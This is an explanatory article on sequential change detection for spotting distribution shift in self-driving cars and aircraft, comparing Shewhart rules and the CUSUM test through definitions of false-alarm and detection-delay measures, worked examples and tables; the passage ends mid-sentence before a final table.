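# Sequential detection of distribution shift in autonomous vehicles and aircraft: detection speed against false alarms

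## What a change monitor does and why it makes two kinds of error

Sequential change detection, also called quickest change detection, is the branch of statistics concerned with quickly detecting a change, at some unknown time, in the source of a stream of readings. Engineers apply it to self-driving cars and aircraft, where much of the software was trained on recorded data and works reliably only while conditions resemble that data. A change monitor is a small program that runs beside such software, follows a stream of numbers about it, and raises an alarm when the numbers no longer fit normal operation. A monitor that acts on weak evidence will often raise false alarms, but waiting for strong evidence delays the alarm, which may then come too late to be useful in a moving vehicle.

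Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, give the example of a car at a snow-covered junction. The car uses a trajectory predictor, a program that forecasts where the surrounding vehicles will be over the next few seconds so that the car can plan its path. The predictor was trained on recordings with little or no snow. Snow changes road grip, visibility and how other drivers behave, so the forecasts can become much less accurate. Yet the predicted paths still make sense on the map, and the uncertainty the predictor reports does not rise. The warning therefore has to come from outside the predictor, by comparing its forecasts with what the other cars then did.

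An aircraft can have a similar problem in perfect weather. In *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022) used a flight simulator to taxi an aircraft along a runway, with a neural network estimating the distance to the centreline from camera images. They then turned the camera slightly, as if something had knocked it. The images still showed a runway, but the network's estimates became bad enough to send the aircraft off it. Machine-learning researchers call such images, and the snowy junction, out-of-distribution (OOD) data, meaning data from a different distribution than the training data.

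### From a stream of readings to an alarm

A monitor for the car in the snow works from a stream of readings. Suppose that ten times a second the predictor forecasts where the neighbouring vehicles will drive, while the car's sensors record where they actually drive. Each tenth of a second is then one time step.

The monitor turns each reading into a score, a single number that should stay small in normal operation. Guo and Su use the prediction error, for instance the average distance between a neighbouring vehicle's forecast path and its actual path. Their monitor needs only this error, so it works with any predictor. However, it can't fully score a three-second forecast until three seconds have passed, and that wait is added to any delay from the test itself.

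The choice of score also limits what a monitor can find. Luo and colleagues mention a bolt that slowly works loose while the machine keeps performing well, until the bolt falls out. A monitor that scores only whether the task succeeded would raise no alarm before then, but one that scores the software's inputs might detect the problem earlier.

The monitor then uses each score to update a running number called the statistic. The statistic may be the latest score, an average over the last minute, or a sum that grows for as long as the scores look suspicious. The alarm goes off when the statistic reaches a set value, called the threshold. How the vehicle responds to the alarm is a separate design question. In *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo, Banerjee and colleagues (2024) would have the car hand control back to a human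 driver, which requires a driver to be present and the alarm to come early enough for the driver to take over.

The change point is the unknown time step at which the scores start to follow a different distribution. Before it, the scores follow the pre-change distribution, which engineers can estimate from past driving. After it, they follow the post-change distribution, which is usually unknown in advance because it depends on the cause, such as snow, fog or a failing sensor. A false alarm is an alarm before the change point. The detection delay is the number of time steps from the change point to a correct alarm.

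In a one-off test, such as a medical screening, the two possible errors are a false positive and a miss. A monitor keeps taking readings, so if a shift lasts and shows up in the scores, the statistic will normally reach the threshold eventually. The second error is therefore late detection rather than a miss. One can eliminate either error alone. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, note that a monitor which declares a change before the change point has zero delay but raises a false alarm, while a monitor that never alarms has no false alarms but never detects the change.

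A simulation in Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, shows the conflict between detecting a change quickly and avoiding false alarms. The readings scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1 until reading 500, then around 0.1, a change far too small to see in a plot. With a threshold of 2, their test raises the alarm 60 readings after the change. A threshold of 1 would make it react sooner, but it also causes a false alarm at reading 112. Veeravalli and Banerjee run a different test on a stream with the same small change and need around 500 readings to detect it. These are single simulated runs, so we can't infer much from either delay, including which test is better. Xie and colleagues point out that 60 readings take two months at one reading a day and one second at 60 readings a second.

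### One rare reading or a lasting shift

A distribution shift lasts, whereas a single odd reading can come from a brief event. When a driver ahead brakes hard for a dog, the forecast of that car's position misses by several metres, but traffic flows as before a few seconds later. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, describe a delivery drone whose vision system was trained on daytime images. It makes sporadic errors by day, which may be tolerable, but makes them consistently at night.

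A single reading can rarely separate the two cases. Suppose that scores before a shift follow the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that a shift would raise the mean to 1. A score of 3 is then about 12 times as probable after the shift as before it. But shifts are rare. If the chance that one had already happened was 1 in 10,000, a single score of 3 raises it to only about 1 in 800. With the smaller shift in the simulation by Xie and colleagues, from 0 to 0.1, a score of 3 is only 1.3 times as probable after the shift, so it is almost no evidence that one has happened.

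A single score of 2 is unremarkable, since normal operation produces a score above 2 about once in 44 readings. But five scores of 2 in a row, if the readings are independent, are about 1,800 times as probable after the shift to 1 as before it. They raise the chance that the shift has happened from 1 in 10,000 to about 15 per cent. A check that looks at each reading separately, with its limit at 3, would let all five pass.

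The independence condition matters in practice because neighbouring video frames show nearly the same scene. Luo and colleagues warn that several unusual frames from one taxi run may provide no more evidence of a shift than one such frame. They also say it is arguably impossible to tell a shift from a rare event without multiple samples, so they do not offer their monitor as protection against a sudden event in the middle of a run. Checks on single inputs are still needed for such events, because a fast drone that misses a tree in one image may have no time for a second image.

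### Within a trip, across runs, across a fleet

How fast independent evidence comes in depends on the time scale. Within one drive or flight, readings arrive many times a second, but they are strongly correlated. These readings may be prediction errors, scores for camera images, or residuals, which are the differences between what a sensor measures and what a model of the aircraft predicts. The alarm has to come within seconds to help anyone on board. Sinha and colleagues observe that a perception model trains on shuffled images from many trips and kinds of weather, whereas a car on a particular trip will probably meet only one kind. Even an ordinary rainy drive therefore differs from the training mixture.

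The normal level of the scores also changes during a trip. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a drive from a busy downtown to the airport. Prediction errors are high among pedestrians and stop-and-go traffic, then fall on the highway. Both levels are normal, but a threshold set for the highway would cause false alarms downtown, and one set for downtown would be slow to react on the highway.

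A monitor that tracks one machine over many runs can treat each run, such as one taxi along a runway, as a single reading. Luo and colleagues recorded about 30 images in each simulated run and gave their monitor one at random. This discards most of the images but avoids counting the same scene repeatedly. The detection delay is then measured in runs. An aircraft that taxis six times a day takes two days to supply twelve readings, which is acceptable for detecting an ageing sensor but far too slow for a sudden snowfall.

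A fleet gathers episodes in less calendar time because its aircraft operate in parallel. Luo and colleagues think that a fleet could therefore detect even a rapid change in the environment in time, provided that the change does not cause immediate failures. Fleet operators also have fleet-wide measures, such as the rate of some event per day of road testing. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) reports one such rate rising from 0.0110 on the first day to 0.0115 on the second and 0.0118 on the third. In a comparison between weeks, a classifier trained to distinguish the two periods by their driving scenarios was right 53.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, so the mix of scenarios had shifted a little. The same study cautions that a detectable shift in scenarios need not change every performance measure by as much.

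The servers behind a fleet need monitoring too. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) reports that after a software update to the backend of a parking service, the processor load went from a steady level of around 45 per cent to swinging between zero and nearly full. The alarm came about ten minutes later. Such a change is easy to see by eye, so most of the delay was deliberate. To reduce false alarms, the system ran three detectors and raised an alarm only when all three agreed. A ten-minute delay is acceptable when the alarm only recommends retraining a model, but it would be far too long for the car at the junction.

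### A rule with no memory

The statistical methods were first developed in factories. In the 1920s Walter Shewhart, an American engineer, began to plot measurements of manufactured goods on a control chart, where a point outside the control limits was the signal to look for a fault. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test, in which an inspector adds up the evidence item by item and stops as soon as it is strong enough to choose between two hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes the whole sequence, so the test does not cover a process that starts out well and goes wrong later. In 1954 E. S. Page, a statistician at Cambridge, addressed that case with the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which carries evidence from past readings forward. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of the work of the statistician Gary Lorden, also credits Page with two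 measures of performance: the mean time to a false alarm, and the mean time to detection when the change is there from the start. According to Veeravalli and Banerjee, Shewhart and Page wanted schemes that were easy to use and worked well; proofs of optimality came later, with Lorden's among the first.

Shewhart's kind of rule is simple enough to work out in full. Let a monitor take ten independent readings a second, standard normal while all is well, and let it alarm whenever a reading exceeds 3. The probability of this is 0.00135 per reading. The average wait for an event of probability *p* is 1/*p* readings, so a false alarm comes on average every 741 readings, or about 74 seconds. Now let the mean rise by 1. A reading above 3 lies only 2 standard deviations above the new mean, which has probability 0.0228, and detection takes about 44 readings, or 4.4 seconds. (Factory charts usually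 alarm below −3 as well. This doubles the false alarms, and *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook, accordingly gives 370 readings and 43.89.)

No driver would put up with a false alarm every 74 seconds. The obvious remedy is a higher threshold, and the same formula gives its price:

| Threshold | Mean time to a false alarm | Mean time to detect a rise of 1 |
|---|---|---|
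| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| 3 | 74 seconds | 4.4 seconds |
| 4 | 53 minutes | 74 seconds |
| 5 | 97 hours | 53 minutes |

Each detection time equals the false-alarm time in the row above, because raising the mean by 1 has the same effect as lowering the threshold by 1. At a threshold of 5, false alarms are four days apart, which may be tolerable, but the car drives through the snow for most of an hour before the monitor raises an alarm.

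The rule does much better with big jumps. If the mean rises by 3 and the threshold is 3, each reading has a one-in-two chance of setting off the alarm, so detection takes two readings on average. Xie and colleagues cite proofs that, for a given false-alarm rate, a rule of this kind has the best possible chance of raising an alarm at the moment of the change. *Multiple optimality properties of the Shewhart test* (2014) shows that it matches CUSUM as long as the user accepts frequent false alarms. It does poorly when it must detect small, lasting shifts under a strict limit on false alarms, as vehicles often must.

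The rule is slow there because it judges each reading separately. A reading of 2.5 never raises an alarm, however many similar readings came just before it. The textbook chapter also considers a factory chart that plots averages of five readings instead of single ones, with its limits still at three standard deviations. Detecting the rise of 1 then takes about 22 readings instead of 44, and false alarms come every 370 averages, or about 1,850 readings, instead of every 370 readings. Changing the threshold could not improve both figures. But the group size of five is arbitrary, and the chart still discards the earlier readings when a new group begins. This leaves open how much more a monitor could gain by carrying forward the evidence from every reading, and whether the delay would stay short if false alarms had to be hours or days apart.

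## How detection delay and false alarms are defined

The average time to a false alarm and the average time to detection are enough to describe the rule that checks each reading separately, because the chance that a reading sets off the alarm does not depend on earlier readings. A monitor with memory is harder to describe because its chance of a false alarm may differ between the first minute and the tenth hour, and its delay depends on the value of its statistic when the change occurs. Statisticians have therefore proposed several measures of false alarms and of delay, and a test can do well on one measure and badly on another.

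All of the definitions start from the alarm time τ, the time step at which the monitor raises its alarm, which is infinite if it never does. The detection delay is τ − ν, where ν is the change point. An alarm on the first changed reading therefore has a delay of zero, but Veeravalli and Banerjee point out that Gary Lorden's original definition gives it a delay of one. The single-reading rule needs 44 readings to detect a rise of 1, including the one that sets off the alarm, so its delay in this notation is 43. P∞ and E∞ are the probability and expected value when no change ever happens, and Pν and Eν are the probability and expected value when the change happens at step ν.

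### Measures of false alarms

The most common measure is the mean time to false alarm (MTFA), the average number of time steps to an alarm when nothing has changed:

MTFA = E∞[τ]

The false-alarm rate is 1/MTFA, which Xie and colleagues interpret as the frequency of false alarms when the monitor restarts after each one. At ten readings a second, an MTFA of one million steps means one false alarm every 27.8 hours of operation on average. MTFA suits a monitor that runs for long periods and whose false alarms all have similar consequences, such as the loss of half an hour of an engineer's time. It also requires no assumption about when changes happen.

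However, the MTFA is an average, so it does not show when false alarms occur. According to *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026), a limit on the MTFA alone permits "front-loaded" false alarms. In an extreme case, a monitor could toss a coin when the car starts, then raise an alarm at once on heads or wait two million steps before raising one on tails. Its MTFA would be about one million steps, but on average half of all trips would begin with a false alarm.

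Some alarms are so costly that even one false alarm is too many, for instance if the alarm grounds every aircraft of a type. A designer can then limit the lifetime false-alarm probability:

P∞(τ < ∞) ≤ α

With α = 0.01, at most one such monitor in a hundred would ever raise a false alarm, however long they all ran.

Many operators care about something in between, namely the risk during one drive or one landing approach. In 1998 the statistician Tze Leung Lai considered limits on the chance of a false alarm within any *m* consecutive readings. *An Accurate Method for Determining the Pre-Change Run-Length Distribution* (2013) gives two versions, of which the conditional one is

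P∞(*k* < τ ≤ *k* + *m* | τ > *k*) ≤ α for every *k* ≥ 0.

After any number *k* of readings without an alarm, the chance of a false alarm in the next *m* readings must be at most α. The coin-tossing monitor fails this condition at *k* = 0. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2011), in *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection*, report the argument that this local probability suits many surveillance tasks better than the mean time to false alarm (MTFA).

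The window condition also sets a lower bound on the MTFA. The monitor gets through one window without a false alarm with probability at least 1 − α, and through *j* consecutive windows with probability at least (1 − α) to the power *j*. Summing over all the windows gives an MTFA of at least *m*(1 − α)/α. For example, if the risk of a false alarm in any hour is at most 1 per cent, the MTFA is at least 99 hours. But a long MTFA does not guarantee that the window condition holds, as the coin-tossing monitor shows.

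Correlated readings, such as neighbouring video frames, make all these quantities harder to calculate, but a cruder guarantee still holds. If each reading alone has at most probability α of causing a false alarm, the probability of at least one false alarm in *m* readings is at most *m*α, even if the readings are strongly correlated. *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) uses this to show that the MTFA is at least 1/(2α) + 1/2. For the single-reading rule with its limit at 3, this lower bound is 371 readings, about half the MTFA of 741 for independent readings.

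The Bayesian measure, which goes back to work by the mathematician Albert Shiryaev in the early 1960s, treats the change point as random, with a known distribution. Writing Γ for the random change point, the probability of false alarm is

PFA = P(τ < Γ),

the share of runs in which the alarm comes before the change. It answers a question that operators often ask, but the answer depends heavily on how rare changes are. Take a monitor with an MTFA of one million steps and a constant risk of false alarm per step. If the change also has a constant risk per step and comes after 100,000 steps on average, a false alarm precedes it in about 9 per cent of runs. If it comes after 100 million steps on average, the figure is 99 per cent, for the same monitor with the same threshold. The measure is therefore useful where maintenance records provide a failure rate, but much less so for a kind of snowfall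 or sensor fault that nobody has counted.

### Measures of delay

*Beyond boundaries* notes that, under a limit on the MTFA, no single test has the shortest average delay for every possible change point. For example, a designer could lower the threshold around step 1,000 and raise it at other times without changing the MTFA. The test would then be unusually fast for a change at step 1,000 and slow for most others. A designer therefore has to either average the delay over change points or use the delay for the worst one.

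Moshe Pollak proposed in 1985 to take the worst change point but to average over what happened before it. His conditional average detection delay is

CADD = the largest value, over all ν, of Eν[τ − ν | τ ≥ ν].

The condition τ ≥ ν leaves out runs that had already ended in a false alarm. Lorden's earlier measure, from 1971, also takes the worst possible readings before the change. This is the worst-case average detection delay:

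WADD = the largest value, over all ν and all earlier readings, of Eν[(τ − ν)⁺ | readings before ν].

The plus sign means that an alarm before the change counts as zero delay. WADD is never smaller than CADD, because the delay under the worst history is at least as long as the average delay across histories.

WADD can be infinite even when CADD is finite. For example, a monitor might use a running average that keeps 90 per cent of its old value at each step and adds 10 per cent of the new score. A few extremely low scores just before the change would pull the average far down, and it would take a long time to recover. With normally distributed scores, which can be arbitrarily low, this delay has no upper limit, so WADD is infinite. CADD is finite because such extreme scores almost never occur. If the score is the error of a car's trajectory predictor, WADD is finite too, because the error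 can't fall below zero. CUSUM also limits the effect of low scores, by resetting its sum to zero when the sum turns negative.

The choice between Lorden's and Pollak's measures depends on what causes the change. *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) derives criteria from different assumptions about the cause. Pollak's measure belongs to the case where the chance of a change does not depend on the observed history, as *A Numerical Approach to Performance Analysis of Quickest Change-Point Detection Procedures* (2009) also notes. It therefore seems right for snow, whose onset does not depend on the monitor's readings. But an attacker who fakes satellite signals and can see the monitor's statistic could wait until it is low, so Lorden's measure is the prudent choice against such an attacker. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky consider Lorden's measure too pessimistic for most practical purposes,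 but they acknowledge that the test that minimises it is known exactly, while the corresponding problem for Pollak's measure was still unsolved when they wrote. *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection* (2026) studies that problem for finite false-alarm limits.

Veeravalli and Banerjee show that WADD and CADD are equal for two widely used tests, so the dispute makes no difference for them. The tests are CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts, a relative of CUSUM that sums the evidence over all possible change points. Both statistics start at their lowest value, so a change at the first reading is the worst case. An engineer can therefore measure either delay by simulating changes at the first reading, without searching through change points and histories.

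The Bayesian average detection delay is

ADD = E[(τ − Γ)⁺],

averaged over the random change point as well as the readings. In a simulation by Veeravalli and Banerjee, the change comes after 100 readings on average and raises the mean of normal readings from 0 to 1. With a threshold that lets 0.56 per cent of runs end in a false alarm, Shiryaev's test has an ADD of 13.9 readings. Definitions differ here too. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky average only over runs without a false alarm, while Veeravalli and Banerjee include the false alarms as zeros. At the loosest threshold in the simulation, about 12 per cent of runs end in a false alarm, and including them lowers the average delay by the same percentage.

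These definitions cover only the time up to the first alarm. But a monitor on a fleet's servers may run for years and restart after many false alarms before a real change occurs. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky describe a measure for this situation, the stationary average detection delay, which is the average time from a change in the distant future to the next alarm. It suits systems where staff can check and dismiss a false alarm with little effort and where fast detection matters most.

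### Meeting a deadline

A car that must brake before a junction has a fixed time to react, and the average delay may not show how often the alarm comes too late. The same rule has an average delay of 4.4 seconds, but it raises the alarm within two seconds only 37 per cent of the time and takes more than 20 seconds in 1 per cent of cases.

*Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) makes the same objection to average delay for changes that last only a short time, where an alarm after a fixed interval comes too late to prevent a large loss. The designer can then maximise the probability of detection within a deadline of *d* readings,

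Pν(τ < ν + *d* | τ ≥ ν),

for the least favourable ν. *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (2026) studies this aim under a limit on the MTFA, for systems that may go through several episodes of change. It has a version in Pollak's style, which averages over earlier readings, and one in Lorden's style, which takes the worst of them.

One can also fix the acceptable probability of late detection and find the shortest deadline that meets it. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (Huang and Veeravalli, 2025) defines latency as the smallest *d* for which the probability of a delay of *d* readings or more is at most a chosen level, wherever the change falls within a mission of *T* readings. It also limits P∞(τ ≤ *T*), the probability of a false alarm during the mission. These measures suit a single flight or drive because both are based on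 the probability of an error within one mission.

Huang and Veeravalli also prove a lower bound on latency for any test. For a rise of one standard deviation, a ten-hour flight at ten readings a second and a 1 per cent limit on each error, the leading terms of the bound come to about 17 readings, or 1.7 seconds. A flight ten times as long would raise this by 2.3 readings. The bound holds in the limit of long missions, so these figures are only a rough guide to what is possible.

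### Why a limit on one measure does not secure another

A test can have a very long MTFA and still be certain to raise a false alarm eventually. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (Song, 2026) gives the example of an alarm time with a geometric distribution. If a monitor has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm at every step, its MTFA is one million steps, but its chance of getting through *n* steps without an alarm is 0.999999 to the power *n*, which shrinks to zero as *n* grows. Every test with a finite MTFA is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, because any chance of never raising one would make the average alarm time infinite.

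A test with a lifetime false-alarm probability of at most α has an infinite MTFA. At any step *n*, the chance that it has not yet raised an alarm is at least 1 − α, so its MTFA is at least *n*(1 − α) for every *n*. But a test with an infinite MTFA can still be certain to raise a false alarm eventually. For example, if the chance of no alarm through step *n* is 1/*n*, that chance falls toward zero, yet the average wait is infinite.

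The lifetime limit also makes the delay grow without bound as the change comes later. Suppose instead that, for some fixed *d*, the monitor detected a change within *d* readings at least half the time, no matter when it happened. Readings typical of the changed conditions also occur in normal operation, though rarely, so any stretch of *d* normal readings would have at least some fixed positive chance *c* of setting off the alarm. Each successive stretch of *d* readings would then add at least *c* to the lifetime false-alarm probability, which would eventually exceed the limit α. The only exception is a change that produces readings impossible in normal operation, such as a dead sensor's error code.

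This growth can be slow. Huang and Veeravalli keep the lifetime probability of a false alarm below its limit with a threshold that rises as the logarithm of the time elapsed. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, likewise find an extra delay on the order of the logarithm of the change point. After a rise of one standard deviation, each reading adds 0.5 on average to the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable the readings are after the change than before it. Detecting a change after a thousand hours then takes roughly 14 readings longer than after one hour, or 1.4 seconds at ten readings a second. Such a delay could be acceptable for many vehicle monitors, although it would eventually exceed any fixed deadline.

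The problem is worse for a monitor that has to learn during the trip what normal readings look like, because its average delay under a lifetime limit is infinite. If a car drives in snow from the start, snow is normal for that trip, and the monitor must have a probability of at least 1 − α of never raising an alarm. If the snow instead begins after ten minutes, the earlier readings could, by an unlikely coincidence, look just like readings in snow. The monitor therefore has a small but positive chance of never raising an alarm, which makes the average delay infinite. For this reason, Saha and Ramdas give a bound on the delay under a lifetime limit that holds with high probability.

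### From MTFA to the risk on one trip

Published results often give an MTFA, while an operator wants to know how likely a false alarm is on one trip. For a trip of length *T*, in the same units as the MTFA, a simple approximation is

risk ≈ 1 − exp(−*T*/MTFA).

At ten readings a second, an MTFA of one million steps is 27.8 hours. For a ten-hour flight, the ratio of flight time to MTFA is 0.36, and the risk of a false alarm is about 30 per cent. Reducing that risk to 1 per cent would require an MTFA of about 995 hours, or 36 million steps. The last column below gives the risk of at least one false alarm in a hundred ten-hour flights, which a fleet of a hundred aircraft could make in one day.

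| MTFA | One-hour drive | Ten-hour flight | A hundred ten-hour flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27.8 hours | 3.5% | 30% | almost certain |
| 100 hours | 1.0% | 9.5% | almost certain |
| 1,000 hours | 0.1% | 1.0% | 63% |
| 10,000 hours | 0.01% | 0.1% | 9.5% |

The formula assumes that the risk of a false alarm in the next hour is the same however long the monitor has been running. This is almost exactly true of the single-reading rule when its readings are independent. For tests with memory, Pollak and Tartakovsky (2007), in *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times*, prove that under certain conditions the approximation becomes exact as the threshold grows. While nothing has changed, the statistic repeatedly rises a little and falls back. Each rise is almost independent of the others and has a very small chance of reaching the threshold.

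The proof covers tests such as CUSUM, in which the statistic's next value depends only on its present value and the new reading. It assumes that the readings are independent and that their distribution and the threshold stay fixed. The time to reach the threshold must also be long compared with a typical rise and fall of the statistic, because a statistic that starts at zero needs time to reach a high threshold. Xie and colleagues report that engineers also use the approximation outside these conditions and that it is often very accurate. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky are more cautious, saying that the MTFA may not be an adequate measure of false alarms at all without independent readings from a fixed distribution.

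Some tests have bounds that do not rely on the approximation. Saha and Ramdas prove that, with a threshold of *A*, their test has an MTFA of at least *A* and a false-alarm probability of at most *m*/*A* in the first *m* steps. If *A* is one million, the probability of a false alarm on the ten-hour flight is at most 36 per cent, compared with about 30 per cent under the approximation.

*A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016), which applied a change test to blood measurements from heart-attack patients, shows how the formula can help to interpret alarms. With an MTFA of 180 measurements, the formula predicts a false alarm within the first 60 for 28 per cent of patients whose potassium level does not change. Of the patients who survived, 39 per cent had an alarm by then. At a higher threshold, with an MTFA of about 1,203, the formula predicts 5 per cent,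 but 23 per cent had an alarm. The study concluded that potassium levels change in survivors too. That may well be right, but a poor model of normal measurements would also produce more alarms than the formula predicts, and the percentages alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

Vehicles have a similar problem when normal conditions vary between trips. Suppose that a fleet making ten-hour flights records one false alarm per 27.8 flight hours, all on the one flight in ten with heavy turbulence. Only about 10 per cent of flights have a false alarm, because the turbulent ones average 3.6 each and the rest have none, but the formula gives a risk of 30 per cent per flight. In this case, an operator who wants to know the risk per flight should count the flights with a false alarm, separately for calm and turbulent air.

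## The CUSUM test and how delay grows with the false-alarm limit

Page's CUSUM test keeps a running sum of the evidence that the single-reading rule discards. It stores only one number, and its delay grows far more slowly than the single-reading rule's as false alarms become rarer.

### Adding up the evidence

Let *f* be the probability density of a reading before the change and *g* the density after it. The log-likelihood ratio, ln *g*(*x*)/*f*(*x*), is positive if the reading *x* is more probable after the change and negative if it is more probable before. For standard normal readings whose mean rises from 0 to 1, the log-likelihood ratio is *x* − 0.5. A reading of 2 adds 1.5 to the evidence for a change, and a reading of 0 subtracts 0.5.

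If an engineer knew that any change must have begun at step *k*, the obvious statistic would be the sum of the log-likelihood ratios from step *k* onward. Since the change point is unknown, CUSUM uses whichever *k* makes this sum largest. Veeravalli and Banerjee show that this amounts to a maximum-likelihood estimate of the change point. The monitor doesn't have to go back over old readings to find it. When a new reading arrives, the best starting point stays where it was, unless the sum has turned negative, in which case it is better to start afresh from the next reading. This gives the recursion

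W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + ln *g*(x_t)/*f*(x_t)), starting from W_0 = 0,

with an alarm as soon as W_t ≥ *b*.

Before the change, the log-likelihood ratio is negative on average, so the sum tends to fall back to zero. After the change, its average is positive and equals the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how fast evidence builds up. In the example, the average is −0.5 per reading before the change and +0.5 after it. The reset to zero matters because a monitor may run for a long time before anything changes. Without the reset, an hour of normal driving at ten readings a second would lower the sum to about −18,000, and the car would need another hour in the snow to bring the sum back to zero.

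Here is the recursion on eleven invented readings, with a threshold of 4.77. The mean rises from 0 to 1 at reading 6.

| Reading | x | x − 0.5 | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.1 | −1.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | −0.2 | −0.7 | 0.2 |
| 5 | −0.6 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 7 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 4.2 |
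| 11 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 5.0 (alarm) |

The alarm comes on the sixth changed reading, although no reading is above 2.1. The sum was last at zero after reading 5, so the test also correctly estimates that the change began at reading 6. The alarm comes a little sooner than expected because the changed readings happen to average 1.33 instead of 1.

### Why the delay grows with the logarithm

A threshold of *b* = ln γ guarantees a mean time to false alarm (MTFA) of at least γ readings. The guarantee can be explained with a series of bets. While nothing has changed, the likelihood ratio *g*(*x*)/*f*(*x*) averages exactly 1, so a gambler whose money is multiplied by it at each reading is making a fair bet. If a new gambler with one dollar joins at each reading and stakes everything on that reading and every later one, the gamblers have brought *n* dollars after *n* readings. Because the bets are fair,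 their expected total is still *n* dollars.

At the moment of a false alarm, the gamblers' average total also equals the average number of readings up to then. When the CUSUM statistic reaches ln γ, the gambler who joined at the best starting point has at least γ dollars, so the average total and the average number of readings are both at least γ. Veeravalli and Banerjee give this argument for the Shiryaev-Roberts test, which uses the gamblers' total as its statistic. It also applies to CUSUM because the total can't be smaller than what the richest gambler has.

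The delay follows from the drift. After the change the sum rises by the KL divergence *D* at each reading on average, so it takes about

ln γ / *D*

readings to climb from zero to the threshold. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds ln 10 / *D*, or 2.3/*D*, readings to the delay, whether the MTFA was a minute or a year to begin with.

### Why no test can do much better

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, proved the first optimality result of this kind. As γ grows, no test with an MTFA of at least γ can have a worst-case average detection delay (WADD) much below ln γ / *D*, and CUSUM attains this bound. According to *Beyond boundaries*, Lorden analysed CUSUM as a family of simpler tests, one starting at each reading. If each test has a probability of at most α of ever raising a false alarm, the family has an MTFA of at least 1/α and detects a change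 at least as fast as the test that starts when the change occurs.

The remaining step is to show the lower limit on the delay of every other test. The outline below follows Lai's 1998 argument, which also covers the conditional average delay.

1. If a test has an MTFA of γ, there must be some moment at which its chance of a false alarm in the next *m* readings is at most *m*/γ.
2. Suppose that the change happens at that moment. The next *m* readings will typically have a total log-likelihood ratio of about *mD*, which makes them about e^(*mD*) times as probable as they would be without a change.
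3. The chance of an alarm within those *m* readings is therefore at most about e^(*mD*) × *m*/γ, leaving aside rare runs with unusually strong evidence.
4. If *m* is half of ln γ / *D*, this limit is *m*/√γ, which shrinks to zero as γ grows. The same happens at 90 or 99 per cent of ln γ / *D*.

With an MTFA of one million and a *D* of 0.5, half the predicted delay is 14 readings, and the limit in step 3 is about 1.5 per cent. Runs of this length still fairly often contain unusually strong evidence, so the real chance is higher than that limit. The argument becomes exact only for very large γ.

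Lorden's result did not rule out a test that is a few readings faster than CUSUM at a realistic MTFA. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that if the readings are independent and *f* and *g* are known, CUSUM has the smallest WADD of any test at every MTFA. The proof begins by showing that any test's worst-case delay is at least as long as a weighted average of its delays over different change points and histories. If the weights count only changes that begin just after the CUSUM sum resets, this average becomes a ratio that depends only on the values the CUSUM statistic takes while the test is running and nothing has changed. For CUSUM itself, the ratio equals the worst-case delay, because its delay is the same from every reset.

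The second step compares all tests with the same MTFA. Continuing a test while the CUSUM statistic is high makes the ratio worse, so the best policy is to stop as soon as the statistic reaches a fixed level, as CUSUM does. Xie and colleagues note that the theorem strictly applies to a slightly different version, in which the statistic may dip below zero before the reset. With any positive threshold, both versions raise the alarm at the same reading.

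### A shift of one standard deviation

When the mean of normal readings rises by μ standard deviations, the KL divergence is μ²/2, or 0.5 for a rise of 1. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009) gives computed delays for MTFAs of up to 10,000 readings. As the MTFA rises from 1,000 to 10,000 readings, the delay rises from 10.25 to 14.83 readings, counting the one that sets off the alarm. This increase of 4.58 is close to the 4.61 predicted by the logarithmic law. The last two rows of the table extend the paper's figures using the same law.

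| MTFA in readings | MTFA at ten readings a second | ln γ / 0.5 | Average readings to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 seconds | 14 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 18 | 15 |
| 1 million | 28 hours | 28 | about 24 |
| 100 million | 116 days | 37 | about 33 |

The simple formula gives delays that are about four readings too long, mainly because ln γ is a higher threshold than necessary. For an MTFA of 1,000, a threshold of 5.07 is enough, whereas the guarantee uses 6.91. But the formula correctly predicts how delay grows with the false-alarm limit. Going from about one false alarm a day to one every four months adds less than a second of delay.

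At an MTFA of 741 readings, the single-reading rule takes 44 readings to detect a rise of 1. Interpolating in the tables of Moustakides and colleagues gives CUSUM the same MTFA at a threshold of about 4.77, with detection after about 10 readings. The gap widens as the limit on false alarms becomes stricter:

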